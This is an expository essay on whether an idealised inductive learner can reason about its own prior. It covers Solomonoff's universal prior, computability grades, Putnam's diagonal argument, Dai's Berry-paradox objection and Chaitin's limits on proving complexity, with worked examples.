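# Self-referential hypotheses and bounded reasoners: can a learner reason about its own inductive bias?

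## What a prior is and how a hypothesis can mention one

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Mathematicians and philosophers study it using an idealised *learner*, or predictor, which is a rule that takes the observations so far and returns a probability for each possible next observation. Every useful learner favours some patterns over others before there is enough data to distinguish between them, and the assumptions behind that preference are its *inductive bias*. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction, the bias is towards patterns that a short computer program can produce.

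A self-referential hypothesis is a hypothesis about the data that refers to the learner. An example is "The next bit will be the one to which this learner gives less probability." Such hypotheses can also arise in practice. If traders obtain a forecaster's program and bet against it, the prices it has to forecast depend on its own forecasts. The questions are whether a learner can hold such hypotheses without contradiction, whether it can evaluate them with limited computation, and whether they give it any way to examine its own bias.

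### Why a learner needs a bias

In *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a learner predicts a stream of bits. At each step it has seen a finite string x, and it assigns one probability to the next bit being 0 and another to its being 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) recasts other learning problems as continuing a sequence. In classification, for instance, the sequence alternates items with their classes and ends with a new item, whose class the learner must predict.

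A *prior* assigns probabilities before any data arrive. If μ(x) is the probability that the stream begins with x, the learner's forecast of a 1 after x is μ(x1)/μ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Multiplying the forecasts for each successive bit of x gives μ(x), so specifying a prior over streams is equivalent to specifying a learner.

Suppose someone tries to avoid bias by giving all strings of length n the same probability, 2^(−n). After twenty 0s, the string that continues with a 0 and the string that continues with a 1 both have probability 2^(−21), so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is one half. It is still one half after a million 0s. A learner that favours no string over another of the same length therefore learns nothing from the data. The "no free lunch" theorems extend this point by showing that all learning algorithms perform equally badly when averaged over all possible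 data sets.

Rathmanner and Hutter think the averaging is the mistake, since it treats a patternless world as no less likely than an orderly one. Someone who has seen only black ravens does not think the next one is just as likely to be white. They conclude that a learner has to assume some structure but need not specify which. Sterkenburg concludes instead that every method anyone can actually run makes restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and hurt it in others. They disagree about how general a bias can be, but neither offers a learner without one.

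### Simplicity as program length

A bias towards simplicity needs a measure of it. Fix a *universal machine* U, an idealised computer able to run any program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a number made of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but a program that prints the random number has to include it in full. If a shorter program existed, the number would contain some pattern and would not be random.

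The measure depends on U. A program written for one machine runs on another if a translator precedes it, so changing machines alters K by at most the length of a translator, a constant that does not grow with x. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows how this affects predictions. In an ordinary programming language, "print 0 for ever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then 1s for ever". In a perverse language with different basic operations, the order reverses, and a learner that measures simplicity in that language expects a 1 after ten 0s. The choice of machine is therefore part of the learner's bias, because it determines what counts as simple.

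### Mixtures, dominance and regret

A learner can hold several hypotheses at once by combining them in a *mixture*, a weighted sum that serves as a single prior:

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

Each hypothesis μᵢ assigns a probability to every string, and its weight wᵢ is the probability the learner assigns to μᵢ before seeing any data. The weights are positive and sum to at most 1.

Suppose a learner has three hypotheses about a sequence of bits: every bit is 1 (weight 1/2); the bits alternate, starting with 1 (weight 1/4); the bits are tosses of a fair coin (weight 1/4). The data are 1010. After each bit, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the bit's probability under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

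| Bits seen | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Forecast for the bit that came next | Log loss on that bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 5/14 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 0 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 17/18 | 0.08 |
| 1010 | 0 | 16/17 | 1/17 | | |

The last column gives the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability assigned to what happened. A confident correct forecast has a loss near zero, and the surprising second bit accounts for most of the total of 1.91 bits. *Regret* is one predictor's total loss minus another's. The alternating hypothesis gave every bit probability 1, so its loss is zero and the mixture's regret against it is 1.91 bits. Against the coin, which loses one bit per toss, the regret is 1.91 − 4 = −2.09 bits, meaning that the mixture did better.

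The figure of 1.91 has a ceiling that anyone could have calculated before the data came in. Since the sum ξ(x) contains the term wᵢμᵢ(x) and no term is negative,

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x) for every string x.

This property is *dominance*, which means that the mixture assigns every string at least a fixed positive fraction wᵢ of the probability the hypothesis assigns it. Taking logarithms shows that regret never exceeds −log₂ wᵢ. For the alternating hypothesis this bound is 2 bits, regardless of the number of observations. Sterkenburg stresses that the bound holds on every sequence, including those that fit none of the hypotheses. If the data come from one of the hypotheses in the mixture, a stronger result applies, and the mixture's forecasts converge to that hypothesis's with probability 1.

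A hypothesis's weight therefore limits how much more log loss the learner can have than the hypothesis itself. If each hypothesis has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, then the learner's total log loss will never exceed that of a 100-bit hypothesis by more than 100 bits. This guarantee doesn't cover hypotheses outside the mixture, so it matters a good deal whether the mixture can include hypotheses about the prior, and at what weight.

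### Three grades of computability

Solomonoff's mixture contains infinitely many hypotheses, and no program can compute its probabilities exactly. How closely a program can approximate them matters for what follows. Suppose a user wants to know a number f(x).

If f is *computable*, the user names x and a tolerance, and a program halts with an answer inside the tolerance.

If f is *lower semicomputable*, a program can print a sequence of lower bounds on f(x) that never decrease and that converge to f(x). A user who wants to know whether f(x) is greater than 0.3 waits for a bound above 0.3. If f(x) is 0.3 or less, the wait never ends, and the user never knows how far the latest bound is below f(x). One example is the function that equals 1 if a given program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. To compute its lower bounds, we print 0, run the given program, and print 1 if it halts.

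If f is only *limit computable*, the guesses can go up as well as down before they settle. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, liken this to an "anytime algorithm". The user may stop the program at any time and take its current answer, which will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but the user cannot know whether it has. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* notes that a merely limit computable function yields no bound in finite time, unlike a lower semicomputable function, which still yields a bound on one side.

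Division is enough to move a user from the middle grade to the weakest, because the ratio of two numbers that only increase can rise or fall.

### Solomonoff's prior

Take a universal machine that reads its input from left to right and writes output that it can never erase. Feed it coin tosses. Solomonoff's *universal prior*, M, gives to a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

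M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p that make the output begin with x

The sum counts each program only up to the point where x has appeared, so adding unused bits to a program does not make it count again. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to the total, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. As Neth points out, a string thus gains probability both from having a short program and from having many programs.

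Some inputs make the machine write a few bits and then run forever without writing any more. Their probability counts towards the string x they have written but towards neither of its continuations, so M(x) is greater than M(x0) + M(x1). A probability assignment that allows such a shortfall is a *semimeasure*. One can read the missing amount as the probability that the stream stops after x. Sterkenburg is wary of such readings and regards the shortfall as mainly a formal necessity that comes from allowing programs that may never finish.

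Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970 and showed that M can also be described as a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, a class that includes M itself. Up to a constant factor, the weight of each hypothesis in the mixture can be 2^(−K), where K is now the length of the shortest program that picks out that hypothesis from a list of them all. M therefore dominates every hypothesis that a program can compute, and many that a program can only approximate from below.

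M and its forecasts have different grades of computability. One can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length(p)) whenever a program p finishes writing x. The total only rises, so M(x) is lower semicomputable. The forecast of a 1 after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which Leike and Hutter proved is limit computable but not lower semicomputable. Anyone betting with M would have to stop the calculation in every round and use an estimate with no known margin of error.

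### What a hypothesis can mention

In this setting, a hypothesis is a program that takes the bits seen so far and outputs probabilities for the next bit. It mentions the prior if it uses some fact about the prior in its calculation. It might use any of several facts, some of which are much harder to obtain than others.

A hypothesis can most easily mention the text that defines the prior. M has a finite definition, and a finite program approximates it from below. "The data are the binary code of that program, repeated forever" is a computable hypothesis about M's definition. Its complexity is at most slightly more than the program's length.

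A hypothesis might instead use the prior's numerical values. For example, if the binary strings are numbered in order, bit k of the data could be 1 exactly when M gives string k, of length n, a probability above 2^(−n/2). The 1s then mark, roughly, the strings that a program can compress to half their length. A program trying to generate these data can write a 1 as soon as its rising estimate of the probability passes the threshold. When the correct bit is 0, the program waits forever, because no finite amount of calculation can rule out that the estimate will later pass the threshold.

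The learner's actual forecasts are harder again. For M they are only limit computable, and a hypothesis that writes a bit on the strength of a provisional guess cannot take the bit back when the guess changes. There is also a circle here, which would trouble a learner with only a handful of hypotheses just as much. The forecast is an average over the hypotheses, one of which is waiting for the forecast. Suppose that "the next bit is a 1 with whatever probability the learner gives it" has weight w, and that the other hypotheses together forecast a 1 with probability r. The learner's forecast p then has to satisfy

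p = w·p + (1 − w)·r

and the solution is p = r. The self-referential hypothesis simply goes along with the rest. A hypothesis that contradicts the learner at every step, a construction known as diagonalisation, can leave the corresponding equation with no solution.

Last, a hypothesis might mention the simplicity ranking, meaning the complexities K and the weights based on them. One example is "The data list the strings whose complexity is less than half their length." We can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs and recording the length of the shortest one so far to have printed x. A shorter program that is still running may yet print x, so we can't in general tell whether the record is final.

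The probabilities a mixture assigns to strings do not determine the weights it gives its hypotheses. A discussion under *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* contains a small example. Let ν be an equal blend of two hypotheses ν₀ and ν₁. A mixture that gives a weight of one third to each of ν, ν₀ and ν₁ assigns every string the same probability as a mixture that gives one half to ν₀, one half to ν₁ and nothing to ν. The two mixtures always make the same forecasts, even though they weight the hypotheses differently. Similarly, one can weight the hypotheses in M by 2^(−K), which a program can approach from below, or by the chance that random code begins with a description of the hypothesis, which probably no program can approach from below. Both weightings lead to the same M up to a constant factor. A hypothesis about a learner's weights is therefore about something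 that may not be possible to work out from its forecasts alone.

### Why a program's own text is cheap

Self-reference itself might seem to be the obstacle. A program that contained its own text would have to contain the copy inside the copy, and so on without end. The regress is avoidable, as this complete program in the language Python illustrates:

`a='a=%r;print(a%%a)';print(a%a)`

When run, the program prints exactly its own source code. The quoted part is a template with a gap marked %r, and the final instruction prints the template with its own quoted text in the gap. The same string serves as both an instruction for what to print and the text that instruction works on, so no infinite nesting arises.

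Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. Let f(e, y) be any computation that takes a program text e and some data y. Then some program e exists for which

e, run on y, gives the same result as f(e, y).

*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) explains that one can always write a program in terms of its own source. For any computable function f, there is a program e that computes f(e, y) on input y. To construct it, let S(p, x) be the program obtained by fixing the first input of a two-input program p as x, which is a mechanical edit. Now let p be the program that computes f(S(x, x), y) on inputs x and y, and let e = S(p, p). Running e on y means running p on the inputs p and y, which gives f(S(p, p), y), and that is f(e, y).

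*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) lists some uses, among them a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare treat "obtain your own description" as an instruction available to any machine, because one can always convert a machine that uses it into an ordinary machine. A single fixed procedure turns f into e, so the shortest description of e is longer than that of f by at most a constant. If a learner weights hypotheses by 2^(−K), giving a hypothesis access to its own text therefore lowers its weight by at most a constant factor. The hypothesis can also include the definition of M, which adds the length of that definition.

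Kleene's theorem does not guarantee that the resulting program ever gives an answer. Let f(e, y) be "run e on y and add 1". The theorem then supplies a program whose output is its own output plus 1. No number fits that description, but there is no contradiction, because the program calls itself forever and produces nothing, and the theorem allows both sides of its equation to be undefined. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, recalls how requiring an answer does lead to a contradiction. Suppose a procedure always decides correctly whether a machine will accept a given input. We can then build a machine that runs this procedure on itself and its input, and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure is wrong about that machine, so no such procedure exists.

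With the simplicity ranking, too, a hypothesis can quote itself and the definition of K and still have no general method for working out its own complexity or the weight that depends on it. Call a program minimal if no shorter program does the same job. Slides from Harvey Mudd College use the recursion theorem to prove that no procedure can list the minimal programs. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program C that obtains its own text, runs the listing until it finds a program D longer than C, and then does whatever D does. C will find such a D because there are infinitely many minimal programs. But C is shorter than D and does the same job, so D is not minimal, which is a contradiction. C can measure its own length, but K depends on whether a shorter program would do the same job, and no general method can determine that.

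### Four positions

Writers on self-referential hypotheses disagree about what a learner should do about facts that are easy to mention but hard to evaluate. Some hold that any prior we can define can be defeated by a hypothesis about that prior. Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that M loses nothing important through what it leaves out. Another group gives programs access to a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle randomises where a fixed answer would contradict itself, which makes hypotheses about the learner's own forecasts consistent. Others keep the reasoner computable and hold that it can form beliefs about itself gradually, as a *logical inductor* does. A logical inductor sets prices on logical sentences so that no efficient trading strategy can exploit those prices without limit.

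## The argument that every definable prior misses a simple hypothesis

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued, against Rudolf Carnap, that nobody could write down a single correct rule for learning from experience. Carnap wanted to define "degree of confirmation", the probability that evidence gives to a hypothesis, as exactly as logicians define proof. Putnam objected that anyone who has such a rule can use it to construct data on which it fails. Wei Dai later extended the objection from rules that a computer can run to any prior that anyone can define.

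### Putnam's diagonal argument

Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out what Putnam demanded of Carnap's rule. Scientists would sooner or later notice any pattern that a program can generate, so a faithful reconstruction of their reasoning should notice it too. The rule should also be one that a machine could carry out. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg restates both demands for any predictor p:

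- p is reliable, meaning that on every computable sequence its probability for the correct next bit tends to 1;
- p is computable.

No predictor is both computable and reliable. Suppose p is computable. Then a program can build an infinite sequence one bit at a time by running p on the bits so far and writing down a bit to which p gives probability 1/2 or less. Such a bit always exists because the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. The resulting sequence is computable, but p's probability for the correct next bit never rises above 1/2, so it cannot tend to 1, and p is not reliable.

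At every step, p incurs at least one bit of log loss, while the program that generates the sequence incurs none when used as a predictor. After t steps, p's regret is therefore at least t bits, so it eventually exceeds any fixed bound of the kind that dominance provides.

A program may be able to compute p's probabilities only to within a tolerance. Legg explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that this barely reduces p's loss, because the tolerance can be as small as we like. If the estimates are within 0.01, the bit with the lower estimate has a true probability of at most 0.51, and p's loss is still at least 0.97 bits per step.

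Laplace's rule of succession is a good first example. After n bits, k of which are 1s, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. In this example, the diagonal program chooses 1 whenever the rule makes the two bits equally likely.

| Bits seen | Laplace's forecast of a 1 | Bit the program writes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 (tie) | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
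| 10 | 1/2 | 1 (tie) | 1.00 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 (tie) | 1.00 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The sequence continues as 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Laplace's rule uses only the counts of 1s and 0s, so it treats the data like tosses of a nearly fair coin. It gives the first ten bits a probability of 5!·5!/11! = 1/2,772, a loss of 11.4 bits, and loses about 1,005 bits on the first thousand. The hypothesis "alternate, starting with 1" loses nothing, and a mixture that gives it a weight of 1/4 never loses more than 2 bits.

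Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem. An equal mixture of Laplace's rule and "alternate" does well on 1010…, but it has a diagonal sequence of its own. The mixture's first forecast of a 1 is 3/4, so the new sequence starts with a 0. That eliminates "alternate", so the mixture then predicts as Laplace's rule does. The sequence continues 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the mixture loses at least one bit on each symbol. Every further repair produces another computable predictor, to which the same construction applies.

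The argument matters more because the sequence that defeats a computable learner can be about as simple as the learner, by the measure that a simplicity bias uses. Legg shows this for predictors that name the next bit outright instead of giving probabilities. For any such computable predictor p, there is a sequence on which p is wrong at every step and whose complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant. A program can generate this sequence by running the shortest program for p and writing the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. Such predictors exist, and roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits are enough for one.

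Carnap could avoid this objection because he was willing to consider only laws "of finite span", in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding symbols. "Alternate" is such a law, but Putnam's example, that the prime-numbered positions are red, is not, and Carnap thought no physicist would take it seriously. If a rule learns every law of finite span, its diagonal sequence cannot follow any of them, so Carnap could consistently deny that missing the sequence was a failure. In the paper that Carnap was answering, Putnam had argued that existing inductive methods could establish the pattern of the primes, and that an adequate reconstruction of those methods had to be able to do so too. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what scientists can do, and the diagonal construction does not support it.

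Putnam also believed that a different method could meet both demands. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and at each moment they use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg answers that the comparison is unfair, because the method is only a framework until someone specifies where the proposals come from. If a program supplies them, the whole method is a program and has a diagonal sequence like any other. If they come from an unspecified source of human ingenuity, a Bayesian could also add new hypotheses to a mixture as people think of them.

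### Predictors that no program can compute

Solomonoff's prior M is reliable on every computable sequence, and Putnam's proof does not apply to it because it is not computable. M belongs to the class of semimeasures that it dominates, whereas no computable prior dominates all the computable ones. But a learner uses forecasts, and Sterkenburg gives a short diagonal proof that M's forecasts are not even lower semicomputable.

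If they were, an algorithm could build a sequence as follows. It considers longer and longer runs of 1s, improving its lower bounds on M's forecast of another 1 after each run, until one of the bounds passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "all 1s" is a computable sequence and M is reliable on it. The algorithm then writes that run followed by a 0, and repeats the process from there. Every search ends, so the resulting sequence is computable. Yet M gives 1 a probability above 1/2 at each of the infinitely many places where the next symbol is 0, which contradicts its reliability.

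M's forecasts are limit computable, but no limit computable predictor is best among all limit computable predictors. Putnam's original construction shows this if we give the diagonal program a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever halts. The program can then compute a limit computable forecast to any tolerance and write the less likely bit. The resulting sequence is itself limit computable. Applied to M, the construction gives a sequence on which M loses about one bit per step forever, and whose definition is only slightly longer than M's. Sterkenburg notes that the two diagonal proofs repeat at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a series of grades of computability defined by stronger and stronger oracles.

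### Dai's argument from Berry's paradox

Berry's paradox concerns the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". The phrase has ten words, so it seems to define the very integer that it describes as not definable so briefly. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, turned this into an argument about priors. Take any probability distribution P over the integers, and let x be the smallest integer for which

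P(x) < 1/(3↑↑↑3).

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. The description of x is short, so a prior that favours simplicity should not give x such a tiny probability, but P does by the definition of x. Dai concluded that P is not a universal prior, and the same argument applies to any distribution.

Abram Demski asked Dai whether the argument depended on assuming that probability should follow description length. Dai replied with a version that uses only dominance. It refers to a hierarchy of languages due to the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that a sufficiently rich language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Each language in the hierarchy can define truth for the one below it. Dai claimed that for any prior P definable at level L of this hierarchy, there is a prior P′, definable at level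 L + 1 or lower, that P does not dominate.

This is a slightly tidied form of the construction. For each n, let xₙ be the first object to which P gives a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑n). Let P′ give every object half the probability that P gives it, and give each xₙ an extra 3^(−n). The extras 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … sum to 1/2, so P′ is a probability distribution. When n is 2, P gives x₂ less than one chance in 7.6 trillion, while P′ gives it at least one in nine. When n is 3, the probability under P is already too small to write in ordinary notation. Since the ratio P(xₙ)/P′(xₙ) falls towards zero, no constant c > 0 satisfies P(xₙ) ≥ c·P′(xₙ) for every n, so P does not dominate P′.

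Demski suggested that the trouble might come from talking about all well-defined priors at once, as older paradoxes come from talking about all sets or all truths. Dai answered that the argument would still be an easy way to refute any particular candidate. Dai is right, but the argument produces a different P′ for each P, and some other prior one level up will dominate both, so no single hypothesis defeats every prior.

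### A prior of 1,000 bits

For a computable prior, the argument can be made without Tarski's hierarchy or enormous numbers. Suppose a 1,000-bit program computes a prior P over the integers, and P's values are exact fractions. Let x be the smallest integer for which P(x) is below 2^(−10,000). Such an x exists because at most 2^10,000 integers can have a probability of 2^(−10,000) or more without the total exceeding 1.

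The following program prints x: compute P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, stop at the first value below 2^(−10,000), and print the integer that gave it. We can estimate its length as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) does for a similar program:

- 1,000 bits for P;
- about 30 bits to state the number 10,000 in a form that marks its own end, using 2 log₂ B + 1 bits for a number B;
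- a fixed number of bits for the loop and the comparison, say 70.

The total is roughly 1,100 bits. The search may take an extremely long time, but K ignores running time. A learner that weights programs by 2^(−length) therefore gives x a probability of at least 2^(−1,100), while P gives it less than 2^(−10,000). If x appears in the data, P's loss on it is over 10,000 bits, and its regret against the other learner is more than 8,900 bits.

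In the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, where Dai restated the argument in 2012, one reader objected that the description of x has to include P, and so may not be short. The objection is fair if the threshold is fixed. If P's shortest program had a million bits, the description of x would also have about a million, and a probability of 2^(−10,000) would be higher than x's complexity warrants. But the critic of P can choose the threshold after seeing P. In this example, a threshold of 2^(−10,000,000) works, and stating the larger number takes only about 20 more bits. So every computable prior gives far too little probability to some integer whose program is only slightly longer than the prior's.

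### Why the same description fails against M

M has a short definition, so it seems to be an ideal target. Let x be the first binary string, in order of length, for which M(x) is below 2^(−10,000). There are 2^10,001 strings of 10,001 bits, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is below the threshold and x has at most 10,001 bits.

However, no short program prints this string. If a program of length ℓ prints x, then M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ). Since M(x) is below 2^(−10,000), ℓ must be more than 10,000. The definition of x might take a few hundred bits, but it cannot be turned into a program of similar length. One reader told Dai under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) that the description "cannot be used to compute x".

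The search fails at the comparison, because rising lower bounds on M(x) can never confirm that M(x) is below the threshold. A program can at best keep as its candidate the first string whose lower bound has not yet passed the threshold, and move on when that bound passes it. Only finitely many strings come before x, so the candidate eventually reaches x and stays there, but no step of the program can confirm that it has reached x. The string x is therefore limit computable, and M need not give limit computable hypotheses any weight.

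Dai accepted that the description computes nothing, but replied that we cannot be sure the world is computable. Unknown physics might allow someone to build a device that finds x and shows it to us. If that is possible at all, he argued, a correct account of induction should give x a probability well above the threshold, because x has a short definition even though it has no short program.

The argument is a proof against any computable P, and a program would print the string it produces. Applying it to M requires the further premise that short definitions deserve weight whether or not anyone can compute with them. A different commenter preferred to extend the word "computable" to cover the device's output if such a device existed. That would call for a stronger prior than M, based on programs that can use the device, but Dai argues that this prior would also have a string that its programs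 could not print. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the 2009 discussion that no computable rival can beat M by more than a bounded log loss in any world, which leaves open whether M assigns the right probabilities to uncomputable worlds.

### A device that decides truth

Dai had raised the issue of uncomputable worlds earlier, in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). In the story he tells there, aliens offer to sell us black boxes that they say are halting oracles. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes, and many people are ready to buy. An artificial intelligence that reasons with the universal prior forbids the sale, because it gives zero probability to the existence of halting oracles and so attributes the sample's correct answers to luck. Dai thought that people would not reason like this, and that the formal theory was therefore missing something.

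M would predict better than the story suggests. Suppose we submit the first million programs in numerical order, and the box answers every query correctly. Anyone who knew how many of those programs halt could find all the answers by running them in parallel until that many had stopped, since the rest never will. Stating the number one million takes about 40 bits and the count takes another 20, so a program of about 60 bits plus a constant prints the million answers. M's total loss on them is at most the length of that program, compared with a million bits for a predictor that gives each answer probability one half. M's forecasts therefore come to agree with the box nearly all the time, even though M never gives positive probability to the claim that the box will always be right.

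Ben Goertzel made a related point in his mailing-list reply, *RE: is induction unformalizable?* (2005). He wrote that if we think of induction in terms of experience, such paradoxes never occur in the experience of any finite system. A finite record of a box's answers is a finite string, and M gives every finite string some probability. No such record can therefore contradict M, but this doesn't give a learner using M the belief Dai wanted, which is about what the box is and not just what it has answered so far.

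A prior might give positive probability to a halting oracle if it used descriptions other than programs. Dai had earlier proposed a prior that uses definitions in set theory, the language in which mathematicians can express nearly everything they do. A definition of length l contributes n^(−l) to the probability of the object it defines, where n is the number of symbols in the alphabet. A halting oracle has a short definition in set theory, so this prior gives it positive weight.

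Now suppose the aliens offer a box that decides whether any given sentence of set theory is true. Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of set theory defines the box's behaviour. If some formula True(s) held for exactly the true sentences, the kind of substitution that lets a program use its own text would yield a sentence S equivalent to "True(S) does not hold". S would then be true if and only if it was not true, a contradiction. The set-theoretic prior therefore gives the box zero probability. A person would presumably give the aliens' claim a very small probability, but not zero. The argument works for any sufficiently rich language in which one might express a prior. In 2012 Dai applied it to second-order logic, which some had suggested as a basis for a better form of Solomonoff's theory.

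Yudkowsky at first replied that zero might be the correct answer. He argued that the box is part of the universe, so we could ask it about a sentence that refers to its own output, and no consistent world contains a box that answers all such questions truthfully. Dai pointed out that his box answers questions about a particular logic, not about the universe that contains it. Such a universe is consistent, but describing it requires a stronger language than the one the box decides. Yudkowsky then addressed the phrase "for any formal language", arguing that no language in a collection can define truth for the whole collection, so we do not know how to specify a prior that covers every language. Dai agreed that the difficulty extends beyond Solomonoff's theory, but he still wanted either a method of induction that gives all such boxes some probability or a principled reason for giving some of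 them zero probability.

Richer languages can also make a prior harder to approximate. Another commenter asked what a set-theoretic prior should do with the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. Dai answered that the description should count towards whichever digit is correct, even though nobody can say which. A program can approximate M from below, but there may be no way to approximate some values of a set-theoretic prior.

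Given the Tarski argument, we can either restrict hypotheses to a fixed class, which leaves some conceivable worlds with no weight, or require that every definable world get some weight, a requirement no definable prior can meet. In 2005, Dai was unsure whether induction cannot be formalised, whether the right formalism is still to be found, or whether our intuitions are mistaken. He still listed Solomonoff induction among the open difficulties in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025).

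### What a learner can certify about simplicity

Searches like the one in Berry's paradox also limit what a learner can establish about its own simplicity ranking. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* uses one to prove that no program computes K. If one did, a second program could search the integers for the first z with K(z) > B and print it. The second program needs 2 log₂ B + 1 bits to encode B, plus a constant, so for large B it is shorter than B bits. This is a contradiction, because K(z) > B means that no program of B bits or fewer can print z.

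Gregory Chaitin showed in 1971 that attempts to prove particular facts about K also fail beyond a certain point. His theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for which a program can check proofs, that is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic. As Kritchman and Raz (2010) state it in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, for each such system there is a number L such that the system does not prove "K(x) > L" for any x.

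The proof uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first that proves a statement of the form "K(x) > L", and prints that x. The program contains the proof checker, whose length is fixed, and the number L, which takes about 2 log₂ L bits, so we can choose L large enough that the whole program is shorter than L bits. If the system proves any such statement, the program halts and prints some x, so K(x) is less than L and the statement is false. The system can prove this too, by setting out the program's run step by step. It would then prove both "K(x) > L" and its negation, which a consistent system cannot do. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) points out that the search would return the first x to appear in such a proof, whereas Berry's phrase describes the smallest integer of its kind.

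If the proof checker and the search instructions take, say, 5,000 bits, then L can be 5,030, because stating that number takes fewer than 30 bits. Nearly every million-bit string has a complexity far above 5,030, because there are fewer than 2^5,031 programs of 5,030 bits or less. But the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 5,030.

A learner can prove an upper bound on complexity much more easily than it can prove that a hypothesis is the simplest. If it finds a 300-bit program that fits the data, it has proved that the complexity is at most 300 bits, which gives a lower bound on the weight. To prove that the program is the shortest, it has to rule out every shorter one. Chaitin states in *The Berry Paradox* that proving this for an N-bit program requires N bits of axioms. A learner with fixed axioms can therefore certify the simplest hypothesis only when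 that hypothesis is short compared with the axioms.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic information theory*, apply the search to proofs that a string is random, meaning that it has no description much shorter than itself. A sound system cannot prove this of strings much longer than the system's own description. So a learner that finds no patterns in a long record also cannot prove that there are none, however long it looks.

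A learner could identify the complex numbers in a finite range by elimination if it knew how many there were. Every true statement "K(y) ≤ L" has a proof, which consists of running the right program, so the learner could collect these proofs until only the complex numbers remained. Kritchman and Raz apply this method to the integers from 0 to 2^(L+1). At least one of them must have a complexity above L, because there are too few short programs to print them all. If exactly one did, the learner could prove all the others simple and then conclude that the last was complex. A consistent system cannot prove that conclusion, so there must be at least two. The learner would then need their exact number as a new axiom, which can take about L bits to state. This agrees with Chaitin's estimate of how much information the axioms must add.

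The theorem also limits what a learner can prove about its own abilities. Legg showed that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n has a complexity of at least n minus a constant. A proof that a particular predictor has this ability would also prove that its complexity is at least that high, and a consistent system contains no such proof once n is large enough. For example, a learner might be able to learn every hypothesis of up to a million bits but be unable to prove this from axioms of a few thousand bits.

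## The argument that Solomonoff's prior loses nothing a computable rival could gain

Defenders of M can accept everything Dai proved about strings with short definitions and still deny that it matters. A rival to M has to produce forecasts, and if a program produces them, M's total log loss exceeds the rival's by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. This defence depends on the fact that Levin's class of hypotheses, unlike the class of computable priors, contains a member that dominates the whole class.

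### Programs that never answer

Diagonalisation takes a list of functions and constructs a function that is not on it. Suppose a program could list exactly the computable functions that return a whole number for every whole-number input, as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Then g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1 would also be computable and would always return a whole number, so it would be on the list as some fₖ. But then fₖ(k) = fₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible. Therefore no program can list exactly the computable functions that always return an answer.

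A program can list all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. Sterkenburg explains that the diagonal function then causes no contradiction. It appears in the list at some position k, and on input k it calls itself forever, so neither side of the equation has a value.

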